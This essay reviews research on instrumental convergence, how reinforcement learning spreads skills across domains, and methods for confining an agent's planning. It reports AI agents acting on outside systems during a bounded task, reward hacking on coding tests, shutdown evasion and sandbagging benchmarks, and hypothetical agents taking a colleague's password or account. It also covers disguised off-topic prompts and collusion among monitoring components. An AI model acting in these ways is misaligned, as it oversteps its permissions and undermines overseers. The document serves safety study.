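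Instrumental convergence is the idea that capable agents will tend to pursue certain intermediate goals, such as avoiding shutdown or gaining resources, because these help with almost any final goal. Reinforcement learning might make these goals more common, since it directly rewards success. In 2025, He and colleagues created InstrumentalEval, a benchmark that tests for them. Its 76 tasks fall into six groups, including evading shutdown, self-replication, hacking computers and pretending to be aligned.

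Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, applied it to 16 published copies of OLMo-3-7B-Think from different points in its training. The model was trained first with supervised fine-tuning, then with direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of better and worse answers, and finally with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. GPT-4o scored each response from 0 to 1 for instrumental reasoning, and the researchers counted responses that scored at least 0.5.

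| Point in training | Instrumental responses | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| After supervised fine-tuning | 25.0% | 15.8 to 35.5 |
| After DPO | 38.2% | 27.6 to 48.7 |
| Reinforcement learning, step 50 | 38.2% | 27.6 to 50.0 |
| Step 175 | 34.2% | 23.7 to 44.7 |
| Step 200 | 46.1% | 34.2 to 57.9 |
| Step 275 | 38.2% | 27.6 to 48.7 |
| Step 800 | 22.4% | 13.2 to 31.6 |
| Final model | 11.8% | 5.3 to 19.7 |

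Alparslan and colleagues describe this as an early rise followed by a fall. But most of the rise happened during DPO, before reinforcement learning began. The peak at step 200 is only six tasks above the score after DPO, and the checkpoints just before and after it scored much lower, so it could easily be noise. The fall is better established. Between supervised fine-tuning and the final model, 13 tasks changed from instrumental to not instrumental and only three changed the other way. If training had made no difference, a split at least that uneven would happen about 2% of the time. Preliminary results for a 32-billion-parameter version also show a fall, from 35.5% to 22.4%.

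The scores depend heavily on the judge. When Gemini 2.0 Flash rated the same responses, it agreed with GPT-4o on only 68.75% of them on average, and on 55% at step 200. Two judges who each flagged 46% of responses at random would agree on about 50%, so the ratings at the peak are weak evidence. The two agreed on 88% of the final model's responses, but two judges who each flagged 12% at random would agree on 79%.

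Alparslan and colleagues cut off every response at 1,024 tokens, which is another possible problem. If reinforcement learning made the model think for longer, as it did with R1-Zero, more of the responses from later in training might have ended before the model reached a decision, which alone could lower the score. They checked whether harmful wording in the prompts explained the trend and found that it didn't, but they report no such check for length.

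These tests also measure what a model writes about a hypothetical situation, so a high score wouldn't prove that the model had a goal of its own. *Revisiting the Shutdown Problem* (2026) makes a related criticism of the theory. It argues that the usefulness of self-preservation for many goals doesn't imply that an agent will pursue it, let alone resist shutdown catastrophically. That conclusion needs further strong premises, and the paper argues that experiments so far provide much too little evidence to replace them.

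### Good conduct can spread too

Since cheating on code can make a model behave worse in other domains, rewarding good conduct in one domain might also improve its conduct in others. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) tested this at OpenAI in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*. They defined 15 traits, including truthfulness, openness to correction and caution about irreversible harm, and had a language model write realistic conversations that put these traits under pressure in 12 domains. In one conversation, a director wants brighter lights on a fleet of warehouse robots before an important visit, and the model has to suggest something safer than updating all 620 robots while most of them are working.

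They replaced 5% of an ordinary reinforcement learning mixture with these conversations and rewarded answers that showed the traits. The comparison model trained from the same starting point with the same amount of computing power, but only on the ordinary mixture. The trait-trained model did better on 44 of 53 tests of alignment, safety and health advice, with an average gain of 9.1 points. Thirty improvements and three declines were statistically significant.

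Two more runs tested transfer between domains more directly. In one, all the added conversations were about health. The model improved on 17 of 19 tests outside health, by 11.3 points on average. On impossible programming tasks, where a model can pass the tests only by cheating, its score for avoiding reward hacking rose from 0.136 to 0.400. In the other run, Jagadeesh and colleagues removed all conversations about health and science, and the model still improved on tests of health advice.

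The most informative part of the study is its control for reward, which used the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness instead of the traits. The model showed no significant improvement on any of ten representative tests under this control, whereas rewarding the traits significantly improved its results on seven. The gains therefore depended on which conduct was rewarded, and reading about difficult situations wasn't enough.

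However, 95% of the health-only model's training was the ordinary mixture, so the experiment shows that narrow extra training can change a general model's conduct, but not what training on health alone would do. Some of the tests may also measure much the same thing as the training. Admitting a false medical claim and admitting an inability to solve a programming task may both be forms of honesty. Jagadeesh and colleagues accept this and regard it as part of their hypothesis.

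Refusals account for some of the gain. The trait-trained model refused 23.9% of requests in the alignment tests, while the comparison model refused 13.2%. For everyday requests, the rates were 2.7% and 1.5%. But the trait-trained model still did better on 19 of 20 tests when the researchers counted only cases where neither model refused.

Better recognition of tests could also account for some of the improvement. To check, the researchers looked at the 16 tests built from real users' conversations, which look less like tests. The model improved on 14, but by only 3.6 points on average, which implies an average gain of about 11.5 points on the other 37. The two groups cover different things, so this doesn't prove that the model behaved better because it noticed the tests, but it is a reason to expect smaller benefits in ordinary use.

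The training also made good conduct harder to undo. A prompt that told the models to give bad medical guidance cut the comparison model's average score on five health tests from 0.395 to 0.144, and the trait-trained model's from 0.455 to 0.336. Later fine-tuning the trait-trained model on bad medical advice did much less damage outside health than it did to a model that had not been through reinforcement learning, though this difference may come from reinforcement learning in general rather than from the traits.

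One explanation for both the good and the bad results is that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character during pretraining, and later training selects and adjusts the one that answers users. If a reward for honesty in health conversations makes that character more honest, it will also be more honest in other conversations. This resembles the account in which a strategy spreads to prompts with overlapping features, but here the relevant feature is that the assistant is answering, which almost every prompt shares.

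However, alignment doesn't seem to be a single trait. Across OpenAI's models from o3 to GPT-5.5, the average correlation between different alignment tests was only 0.107. That is higher than chance would produce, but a model that did well on one test often did badly on another.

### Reasoning training after lessons about conduct

A developer might instead try to shape a model's conduct early and then train it on maths. OpenAI researchers tested whether the effects of such early training would last, using a model about the size of o4-mini. They trained one copy on 230,000 documents about AI systems that chose to behave well, and a second on the same number of documents about AI systems that chose to behave badly. This stage, called midtraining, came between pretraining and reasoning training, and a third copy skipped it. All three then had supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning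 on maths, coding and reasoning questions, with no safety training.

On multiple-choice questions closely related to the documents, the copies ranked in the expected order, but the gaps were smaller than in earlier work by Tice and colleagues, who created the documents. On tests in ordinary conversation, the copy trained on documents about good AI and the one trained on documents about bad AI mostly did about equally well, and both matched or beat the copy trained on neither. On agentic tests, the copies' average scores didn't differ significantly.

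So the lessons from the documents mostly did not carry over to realistic situations after reasoning training. This is discouraging for developers who hope to instil good conduct in advance with little effort, but it also means that training on documents about misbehaving AI did little lasting harm. The documents totalled about 340 million tokens, and a larger or more varied collection might have had more effect.

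During reinforcement learning for reasoning, the models' conduct scores improved on every conversational test except one about blackmail, although none of the training rewarded good conduct as such. The researchers didn't control for evaluation awareness, so the scores may have risen partly because the models got better at recognising tests.

### Outside the tests

According to OpenAI's August 2026 technical report, the company's agents acted on outside systems in July after being given a bounded cybersecurity evaluation. The incident shows that giving an agent a bounded task is not enough to keep its actions within bounds. Because the agents were general models, it is not evidence of what an agent trained on only one kind of work would do.

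Anthropic investigated cybersecurity incidents involving its own models and found that its pre-release audits had given no warning of misalignment that severe. It has since added tests for this behaviour, including a hacking exercise that an agent can solve only by breaking the rules and going outside the permitted systems. Anthropic couldn't identify a single cause, but it found that one contributing pattern, which it calls biased reasoning, is less common in its newer models. It thinks changes to its reinforcement learning and alignment training are responsible, and gives some evidence.

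## What would keep an agent's planning inside one domain?

Developers can keep particular facts out of a language model and train it to refuse requests outside its job. Neither measure stops the model from planning too broadly while it does that job. Researchers have mostly tested these measures on knowledge and refusals, not on planning. Building a system without general pretraining would confine it much better, but such a system couldn't do most of the work people want from agents. Meanwhile, developers are training models in one domain at a time and then merging the results into one generalist model.

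### Training on narrow tasks

The simplest method, and the one researchers have tested most, is to train an agent only on its intended job. This costs little and limits what the agent practises, but an agent built on a general base model still has everything the model learned in pretraining. Skills can also spread beyond the job, which seems to have happened when a large model trained on office tasks, partly by imitation, got better at repairing software.

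### Choosing training that transfers less

A developer could also choose the kinds of training that transferred badly in earlier experiments. Imitating an expert's actions lowered Qwen3-8B's score on graduate-level science. In the Meta experiments, agents mostly did worse in other environments when they trained without step-by-step thinking or without irrelevant details in their input. Agents trained in these ways also handle change badly, even within their own domain. The researchers weren't studying these choices as safety measures, so they didn't check whether the lost abilities would come back.

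A model may score low on a task and still have the ability to do it. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger et al., 2024) distinguishes between exhibiting an ability and possessing it. A model exhibits an ability if it responds well across a representative set of inputs. It possesses the ability if some reasonable prompt would make it do so, even if nobody has found that prompt. An ability is suppressed if the model possesses it but doesn't exhibit it.

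One study of suppression trained models to hide known abilities. For example, it trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write good programs when the prompt contained a password, and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. For tasks with long answers, such as writing programs or solving maths problems, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration was often enough to restore most of the hidden performance without the password. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations.

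Training on demonstrations from one locked subject usually restored performance in the others too, even when each subject had its own password. Training on a subject the researchers had never locked did little to restore the locked ones. The second result is weak evidence that a developer could keep training a confined agent at its own job without undoing the confinement. But a few examples from one forbidden subject might restore abilities in several.

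Reinforcement learning restored abilities less reliably than demonstrations did. It worked well when the locked model's answers were sometimes right, but worse in maths, where the locked model was imitating a model too weak to find many correct solutions. An agent that almost never succeeds outside its domain might therefore keep failing there under further reinforcement learning, but recover quickly when trained on demonstrations.

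These locks may be unusually easy to break because the researchers added them to finished models. In a toy task, Greenblatt and colleagues also trained small models with the lock in place from the start. Unlocking those models took two to four times as much data, which was still not much.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, compared suppressed knowledge with knowledge a model had never acquired. They applied unlearning, which is further training meant to remove a subject, to a model that had learned medicine, and they pretrained other models without the medical material. The unlearned model was initially much worse than the others at predicting medical text, but it recovered fastest when trained on such text. At 1.8 billion parameters, the model that had never seen medical words needed 13 times as much medical text as the unlearned model to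 catch up with an ordinary model. A developer who looked only at the initial scores would have chosen unlearning, even though its effect was easier to reverse.

### Filtering the pretraining text

Filtering removes text about a subject before pretraining, so the model has little chance to learn it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters to know little about biology that could help someone make a weapon. Their stronger filter removed the 8% to 9% of documents that contained at least two terms from a blocklist. The researchers found no damage to unrelated abilities.

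O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the models the missing biology. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens, over ten times as much as models with earlier defences. Those 300 million tokens are about 0.05% of the 550 billion used in pretraining. They think a determined attacker would find good training data harder to get than computing power. *DETER* (2026) explores whether developers can use the excluded text to make a filtered model harder to retrain.

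Rathi and Radford used a finer filter, which removed individual medical words and phrases and left the rest of each document. Their largest filtered model was as bad at predicting medical text as an ordinary model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. When they removed whole documents instead, the fraction was about 1/30. The 1/7,000 figure is probably an extrapolation, because the smallest model in their main series would have used roughly 1/870 as much computing power as the largest. But the filtered models also scored close to chance on medical exams. Their scores didn't fall in subjects far from medicine, and fell slightly in biology, which is closer.

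Neither study tested whether filtering could remove planning, and there are good reasons to doubt that it could. Information about a particular virus appears in a small share of documents, but people describe plans in recipes, detective stories, work emails and bug reports. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works on precise knowledge from a small set of documents, but not on tendencies such as toxicity, which a model can show without precise knowledge. Planning isn't quite that kind of tendency, but it's at least as widespread in text.

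A filter would also have to catch nearly all of the data it is meant to remove. Rathi and Radford give the example of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model that picked up some basic French from phrases scattered through its English training documents.

Even a perfect filter would remove planning from the intended domain as well as the others. It would be hard to teach planning again in that domain alone through reinforcement learning, which builds on what a model already does some of the time. A model that never planned would rarely complete a long task and earn a reward.

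Filtering pretraining data is better suited to keeping an agent's skills narrow. For instance, a developer could remove material about hacking from the data for a biology agent. Rathi and Radford also suggest filtering out text about how people test and monitor AI systems, which might reduce a model's ability to scheme against its developers. They expect this to work but haven't tried it.

Search tools weaken any filter of this kind. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models answered questions about the missing biology well when the prompt included a relevant scientific abstract. The researchers could prevent this by adding circuit breaking, a form of training that disrupts a model's internal processing of a chosen subject. But none of their defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and put the information in the prompt.

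### Limiting a general model to certain requests

In Carlsmith's second version of the hope, a model may be broadly competent but plans strategically only on certain inputs. The closest existing practice is to train a general model to refuse requests outside its job. Companies have ordinary reasons to want this, since a customer-support assistant doesn't need to write poetry.

*Reducing the Scope of Language Models* (Yunis, Huo and colleagues, 2024) tested several ways of limiting a model's scope on three families of models and found that it was possible. Supervised fine-tuning worked best when the training included many kinds of irrelevant request. When it included only a few, circuit breaking did quite well. The need for variety is a concern because developers can't anticipate everything people will ask.

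More encouragingly, Greenblatt and colleagues found that their password-locked models also performed poorly without the password in subjects that the locking hadn't covered. So a model can learn to hold back an ability by default and use it only when given a particular cue. However, locking each subject with its own password worked less well, especially when the subjects were hard to tell apart. An agent's domain is also usually a much vaguer cue than a password.

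People can also disguise a request. *OffTopicEval* (2025) rewrote off-topic questions as long role-play scenarios that seemed to be part of an assistant's job. For example, a scenario might present the possible answers as ticket labels or options in a company's menu, then ask the assistant to pick one. According to the paper's subtitle, language models enter the wrong chat "almost always".

Another approach is to check the answer instead of the request. *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs* (2025) describes using a second, domain-specific model to judge whether a response is likely to belong to the domain. The second model doesn't see the question, so it can miss that a question is off-topic. For example, "Once a year" is a good answer when someone asks a tax assistant how often to file a report, but the check might also let it through when they ask how often to shower. The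 paper also acknowledges that the check probably can't make a model behave as its developers want, and can only block its responses.

Developers can combine refusals with filtering. When Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions, the model that had never seen medical words refused them about twice as often as an ordinary model, and it rarely refused other requests. The model filtered by document refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. The models filtered by word could tell medicine from other subjects but had trouble telling one branch of medicine from another, so a developer probably couldn't use this method to permit neurology and forbid infectious disease.

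All these methods control which questions a model answers, but an agent can accept a suitable request and still make an unsuitable plan. An office agent asked by a manager to find a free meeting room might find a colleague's password in an email, log in as her and cancel her booking. The request is ordinary office work, and so is each step on its own. The OpenAI agents that acted on outside systems in July had also started with a bounded task. To confine planning, a developer would have to check what the agent does to fulfil a request, and sometimes why, which is much harder than recognizing a question about poetry.

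### Starting without general pretraining

Instead of suppressing a system's broad knowledge, a developer could train the system without it. AlphaZero trained only on games, so it had no hidden knowledge of computer security for anyone to elicit. It is much easier to establish that a system like this is confined to one domain.

The drawback is that the system can do very little else. In 2026, specialized networks without general text pretraining can play board games at a superhuman level, forecast weather and predict the shapes of proteins. In each case, the inputs have a fixed form and developers can measure success precisely. Only the board games involve planning. None of these systems could read a contract, follow a written instruction or ask a colleague what she meant, so they couldn't do the office work described earlier.

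Reinforcement learning alone would add those abilities very slowly. Even a random player often wins when it plays a game against itself, so training has wins to reinforce from the start. But a network with random weights would almost never write a working program or complete a spreadsheet, so nearly every attempt would earn no reward. Even Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which is pretrained, succeeded too rarely in the simulated science laboratory for reinforcement learning to help.

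### Merging specialists into one model

Even if a developer managed to confine a specialist, the specialist might not remain a separate system. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, describe how NVIDIA trained a 30-billion-parameter model in one domain after another and used a merging step to recover skills it had lost. After supervised fine-tuning on many subjects, the training had seven stages:

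1. Reinforcement learning on following instructions
2. Reinforcement learning on a mix of science questions, office tools and structured output
3. Merging
4. Reinforcement learning from human preferences
5. Reinforcement learning on long documents
6. Reinforcement learning on competitive programming
7. Reinforcement learning on software engineering

The order of training stages matters because one stage can damage skills learned in another. For example, training a model to follow exact instructions can make its answers less appealing to people, and training with checkable rewards can shorten its reasoning and hurt its maths.

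The merging step uses on-policy distillation with several teachers, and the domain of each prompt determines which one scores the student's answer. The score for a token is

advantage = ln(teacher's probability) − ln(student's probability)

If the teacher gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the student gives it 0.3, the advantage is ln 2, or about +0.69, so training makes the token more likely. If the teacher gives it 0.1 and the student gives it 0.4, the advantage is about −1.39. The advantage is zero where they agree. Distillation provides much more detailed guidance than GRPO, which gives every token in an answer the same advantage.

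NVIDIA's three teachers were versions of the same model. The maths teacher was the model before any reinforcement learning. The second had trained on human preferences from that starting point, and the third came from the first two stages of reinforcement learning. Merging them through distillation took only 40 to 50 steps. In one comparison, 52 steps of distillation raised a score on difficult user requests from 71.5 to 85.5, while training directly on human preferences reached 80.7 after 160 steps.

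The table compares the finished model with Nemotron-3-Nano, which NVIDIA built from the same pretrained model, and with a similar-sized model from Alibaba. The scores are percentages.

| Test | Nemotron-3-Nano | Nemotron-Cascade 2 | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMO AnswerBench (olympiad maths) | 70.4 | 79.3 | 74.8 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming) | 68.3 | 87.2 | 74.6 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 71.5 | 82.9 | 70.2 |
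| τ²-Bench (customer service with tools) | 49.0 | 58.9 | 81.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 38.8 | 50.2 | 69.2 |
| BFCL-V4 (calling functions) | 53.8 | 52.9 | 67.3 |

A single model does better than Nemotron-3-Nano at olympiad maths, customer service and software repairs. The two NVIDIA models differ in all their later training, so the table doesn't show how much the merging contributed. Yang and colleagues think the model trails Alibaba's on agentic tests partly because it needs pretraining richer in knowledge, which would make it even more general.

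Li and colleagues found that sending each prompt to a teacher with expertise in its domain doesn't keep the teachers' influence separate. In one experiment, one teacher was good at maths and the other was better at science and following instructions, and the researchers swapped the subjects they taught. Under both assignments, the student's scores in science, coding and following instructions moved towards those of the teacher that handled more of the prompts.

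In another experiment, the maths teacher came from a different base model than the student. The teacher for science and instructions shared the student's base and was also excellent at maths. When the researchers gave the maths teacher a larger share of the prompts, the student's scores fell on all four maths tests. The student had apparently been learning most of its maths from the other teacher, which never scored a maths prompt. Li and colleagues warn developers not to treat this kind of routing as a safety boundary, although they tested only small models and no agent tasks.

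A teacher's influence spread most when teacher and student shared a base model, as they did at NVIDIA. Yang and colleagues preferred such teachers because they are easy to obtain and already resemble the student. A teacher from another base model influences the student more narrowly but also teaches it less. In one comparison, a 14-billion-parameter teacher from a different base was better at maths than a 7-billion-parameter teacher from the student's own base, yet produced a much weaker student. A developer who wanted to keep specialists' abilities separate would have to accept a weaker student or leave the specialists unmerged.

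## Does the transfer defeat the hope of confined planning?

The hope of narrow competence fails for agents built on general language models, mostly because pretraining had already made them broadly competent. It is harder to judge whether their planning is confined to the domain they were trained in. They often plan in other domains when asked, but the transfer studies don't show that training in one domain makes them pursue objectives of their own in others.

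The argument against the hope goes like this:

1. Reinforcement learning in one domain can improve a general base model's skill in other domains.
2. Planning is part of what improves.
3. A model that can plan in another domain will do so when its input calls for it.
4. The model already knows a lot about the world, including what power would let it do.
5. Restricting the training domain therefore doesn't confine the model's planning.

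### Skill in other domains

The evidence supports premise 1 as long as the claim is that skills can transfer, not that they always do. Maths training improved Qwen models at code, and a large model got better at repairing software after training on office work, though part of that training was imitation learning. Some smaller agents got worse outside their training domain. Those losses offer little protection, because an agent that does slightly worse at a task can usually still do it.

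Gains in other domains are usually much smaller than gains in the training domain, so dangerous competence may stay local. Drexler expected something like this in 2019. He thought that optimizing an AI system hard for one task would strip out its other abilities, much as a race car can't carry a load of passengers and a bus will never set a land speed record. He thought skills far from the task, such as theorem-proving in a vision system, would be "reliably absent".

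His reason was that off-task abilities use up resources. That makes sense when developers choose a system's size and training data to suit one task, but much less when they start with a finished language model. Such a model takes up the same memory whether or not it can write malware, so removing that ability while training it on spreadsheets saves nothing.

Another problem with the objection is that a small gain in skill doesn't imply a low level of skill. Before training began, for example, the office-trained model's success rate on software tasks was already more than three quarters of its final value.

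However, the small size of the gains does matter for superhuman skill. Carlsmith's argument concerns systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion. *AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety*, a blog post from 2024, argues that imitating human text puts only weak pressure on a model to surpass human ability, whereas reinforcement learning rewards solving the problem, regardless of how well humans can do it. If that is right, and most of what reinforcement learning adds stays close to the training domain, an agent could become superhuman at designing proteins while remaining about as persuasive as its base model. This hope is more modest than the hope for narrow competence, which requires the agent to be bad at everything else, and it becomes less reassuring as base models improve.

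Another objection is that the danger comes from the base model and the training domain matters little, because evidence suggests that reinforcement learning mainly brings out abilities the base model already has. This is probably right about the source of the danger, which makes narrow competence even harder to defend. But the training domain can still matter, because it affects which abilities become reliable. Suppose a base model chooses the right step 80% of the time and never recovers from a mistake. It will finish a 20-step task about 1% of the time. If training in another domain raises its reliability to 95% per step, it will finish about 36% of the time.

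### Is planning part of what improves?

A better score in another domain doesn't show that a model has become better at planning. Carlsmith warns that claims of the form "humans do this task using that ability, so AI systems will need it too" have a poor record. When he wrote, it was unclear whether GPT-3-like language models or DeepMind's AlphaStar did high-level planning, even though one might have expected complex programming and the strategy game StarCraft, which AlphaStar plays, to require it. Self-driving cars also operated with much less understanding of their surroundings than one might have expected.

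Arbital's *Consequentialist cognition*, an undated article that Carlsmith attributes to the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, defines consequentialist reasoning as choosing an action because one predicts that it will lead to a preferred outcome. A chess program that searches many moves ahead plans in this way within chess. A program that learned the video game Pong by reinforcement learning might only be repeating what won last time, which can resemble planning, much as a rat repeats the turns that led to food in a familiar maze. Changing the maze reveals the difference, because a rat that only memorized its turns will get lost.

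An agent that had only memorized which buttons to press in one web shop would gain nothing in a held-out environment. Positive transfer therefore suggests that the agent learned something more general, though this might be as simple as writing shorter search queries. Better evidence for premise 2 comes from Gemma, which solved new box-moving puzzles after maths training, and from the office-trained model, which ran tests much more often when it worked on software. These results make the premise plausible for some models, but they don't establish that planning usually improves.

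There are also theoretical reasons to expect planning to appear. Arbital suggests that strong optimization for any target may produce consequentialist reasoning by default. Natural selection doesn't plan, but it selected so strongly for reproduction that it eventually produced humans, who do. The same could happen in machine learning if training searches a wide enough range of possible systems and some of the most effective ones plan.

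Carlsmith similarly argues that training a system on something that doesn't look like planning, such as predicting text, could produce internal planning that its developers didn't expect and might not be able to detect. He thinks this is more likely the more useful planning is for the task.

These arguments explain why planning might appear, but they don't show that it would spread. AlphaZero's developers optimized it heavily, and it plans very well, but only in board games. For a language model, the by-product argument also applies at least as well to pretraining on general text as to later training on maths problems.

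*AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety* argues instead that the important change comes with reinforcement learning. It considers models trained only to predict text relatively safe, because their training doesn't teach them to plan ahead and people can read their reasoning. It argues that reinforcement learning explicitly trains models to plan ahead and rewards strategic and agentic behaviour. Since the reward depends on the final result, the written reasoning may also stop reflecting how the model reached it. The post objects to open-ended reinforcement learning that makes models more capable, but accepts fine-tuning for helpfulness and larger systems that call a language model many times.

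The claim about rewards fits GRPO, in which a useful early step gets credit for a success many steps later. But the post overstates the contrast with text prediction. As Arbital points out, a system that imitates a person reasoning about consequences must represent that reasoning internally. Pretraining text contains a lot of human planning, and the evidence for elicitation suggests that reinforcement learning often strengthens what a model learned from that text. That still leaves a more modest version of the post's worry, that reinforcement learning makes models plan more often and more reliably.

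### Planning on request and planning unasked

Premise 3 can mean two things. A request for an office agent to organize a software migration calls for a plan, and a capable agent will probably make one and carry it out. Developers want agents to do this. The literal reading of narrow planning is already false, because the agent plans outside the domain it trained in.

But the user supplied that objective. Carlsmith points out that a system can plan when given a task and still have no ongoing objectives when it has no task. A system that can plan in a domain therefore doesn't necessarily pursue goals there. Drexler makes the related point that people's life goals don't emerge simply from learning to do many bounded tasks. He sees no reason to expect human-like goals to come with human-like skills.

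This is a good objection to the stronger reading of premise 3, because most transfer studies supply the agent's objective.

The objection is less reassuring because developers don't know which objective their training has produced. Carlsmith describes a system that learns to leave mazes where a green arrow always marks the exit. It could learn to look for the exit or for the arrow, and its developers couldn't tell which from those mazes. If they then moved the arrow, a system that had learned to look for arrows would competently go to the wrong place. Similarly, an agent trained on office tasks might learn to help the person who asked or to satisfy the grader. With a good grader, both objectives lead to much the same behaviour on those tasks, but they could lead to very different behaviour elsewhere.

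The length of the training tasks may matter more than their subject. Carlsmith thinks an agent with short-term objectives would have less reason to deceive people or gather resources, because those strategies often take time to work. He also thinks reinforcement learning on tasks with many sequential steps will probably produce longer-term objectives by default. An office task of 30 or 40 turns begins to resemble such tasks, though still very short compared with running a company.

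Good conduct might spread along with planning. OpenAI found that rewarding good conduct in conversations about health improved a model's conduct in other domains too, so wider planning isn't necessarily more dangerous. But planning still wouldn't be confined, and the developer would be relying on the agent to behave well wherever it plans. Ordinary rewards for solving maths problems or completing spreadsheets don't specifically encourage that. A developer who found a way to stop training from affecting other domains might also stop good conduct from spreading.

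### Knowledge, and systems without pretraining

For a general language model, premise 4 is the easiest to accept, because such a model is trained on a great deal of text about money, institutions and computer security. Drexler doesn't dispute that AI systems can have such knowledge. He considers broad knowledge valuable, and harmless in itself, for tasks as large as engineering a city's transport system. But he warns that similar knowledge could create enormous risks if autonomous corporations used it to maximize profit without constraint. So he disagrees with the argument mainly about what a system uses its knowledge for.

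A model can know about power without using that knowledge in its plans, so the premise alone does not establish the conclusion. The quiz where a high score would block deployment is only limited evidence that models use such knowledge when they plan, since the prompt stated the consequences.

Another objection, which is correct, is that none of this applies to systems without broad pretraining. AlphaGo was trained only on Go, so premise 4 is false for it, and studies of Qwen and Llama models provide little evidence about how its skills might have spread. The argument should be limited to agents that start from general base models.

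Systems without text pretraining will not necessarily be narrow. Carlsmith credits Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, with suggesting that the best way to automate many tasks might be to train general agents first and specialize them afterwards. Developers could train planning agents in environments with many other agents, or through a process resembling evolution, until they had a broad picture of the world, and then fine-tune them for particular jobs. Such agents might know a lot about gaining power without having read about it.

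*Sharp left turn discourse an opinionated review* also considers a future training run that starts from random weights and uses a better learning algorithm than today's. AlphaZero was narrow because it trained only on board games, and random initial weights wouldn't keep an agent narrow in a richer environment.

### Plans that leave the domain

Restricting the training domain could fail to confine planning even without transfer. A base model that can already plan in several domains will still be able to do so after maths training, unless the training damages that ability. Transfer makes the problem worse when it improves the model's planning in other domains.

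A plan can also begin in one domain and continue in another, which takes more than planning separately in each. Arbital calls this cross-domain consequentialism. In its example, a good chess move wins a game, which wins a tournament, and the prize money pays for a rental car that someone can drive to the supermarket to buy milk.

Drexler recalls Marvin Minsky's example of a narrow goal that could lead to a broad plan. A system that aims to play the best possible game of chess could turn every available resource into chess-playing machinery. AlphaZero can't make that plan, because it can represent and choose only moves in its game. A protein-design agent with a general base model and internet access might be able to make a similar one. If it were asked to design a protein and ran short of computing power, it could look for someone else's account to use, which is a step outside protein design.

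Drexler proposes bounding the goal in time and scope, as in his translation example. "Design the best protein you can" concerns a narrower subject than translation but has no natural end. A developer who wants modest plans should probably pay more attention to time limits, permitted resources and stopping conditions than to the subject of the training. These limits wouldn't fully solve the problem, since Anthropic's reward-seeking model had an extremely short-term objective and still acted far outside its task.

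Training in one domain therefore doesn't ensure that an agent will plan only in that domain. The transfer results don't rule out that an agent might never form its own objectives outside its job, but developers would need a reason other than the narrow training to expect this.

### Would developers keep agents narrow?

Even if developers could build agents with narrow skills, they might not want to. Carlsmith grants that specialization has advantages. An iPhone's camera and flashlight are worse than the best separate ones, but people carry the phone because one device that does many things is convenient. One assistant can also be easier to work with than separate ones for email, scheduling and travel, and a flexible robot remains useful when a factory changes its product.

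General training may also be the most efficient way to build a specialized model. For a task like designing a good railway system, there may be too little data to train a model from scratch. Carlsmith gives GPT-3 as an early example of general training followed by specialization. OpenAI trained it on general text, and developers then fine-tuned it for tasks such as coding.

He compares the resulting incentive to a market for tables in which the only affordable wood is flammable. Manufacturers will make flammable tables even if customers would pay just as much for fire-resistant ones. Similarly, developers might build agents with broad skills and knowledge simply because their methods produce such agents.

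However, Carlsmith puts the most weight on planning being useful in itself. It helps in complicated, unfamiliar situations with little room for trial and error, such as launching a product or running an experiment. He would be substantially comforted if planners with strategic awareness had no special advantage at the work people want done. He doesn't rule this out, since many tasks, including translation and classifying proteins, don't seem to need such planners at current levels of performance.

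Drexler replies that developers can get broad ability by combining focused services. He doubted that anyone would find it worthwhile to train a single system end to end for both witty conversation and skilful driving, particularly because researchers had found transfer difficult even between similar games. A driving system might rarely see a child chase a ball into the road, but it could use a separate model of human behaviour that had learned about children from playgrounds. Drexler considers this reuse of skills a powerful form of transfer.

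Combining services would also let people see which abilities a system was using. A system that organizes food production would have good reason to call on services for preparing and delivering food. If it asked for help making neurotoxins and putting them in food, that could trigger a warning.

Drexler's proposal doesn't depend on his doubts about single systems, which now look mistaken because one language model can converse, write code and do office work. *Reframing Superintelligence + LLMs + 4 Years* still presents general intelligence as a property of flexible systems of services. Developers can divide a job among several language models, limit what each can access and record what passes between them.

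But a system can still plan when the job is divided among its parts. Carlsmith imagines automating a chief executive's strategic planning with four systems. One predicts how a plan would affect the company's earnings, and another generates plans that should score well. A third predicts whether a panel of human judges would consider a plan legal and ethical, and the last breaks the plan into tasks. None of the four needs to have the goal of raising the company's earnings within the law, but together they form a system that plans for it.

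Such a design still has an advantage over a single agent, because people can inspect the plan before anything carries it out. They could also do one of the jobs themselves, such as the legal and ethical check. Carlsmith expects competition to make this harder to maintain as AI systems get faster and people slow them down.

The checks also depend on whether the components differ enough to catch one another's mistakes. Drexler argues that many diverse components make collusion difficult, and he lists shared histories and objectives among the conditions that make it easier. Four lightly fine-tuned copies of one language model would share most of their history. A developer who wanted independent checks would probably do better with models of different origins.
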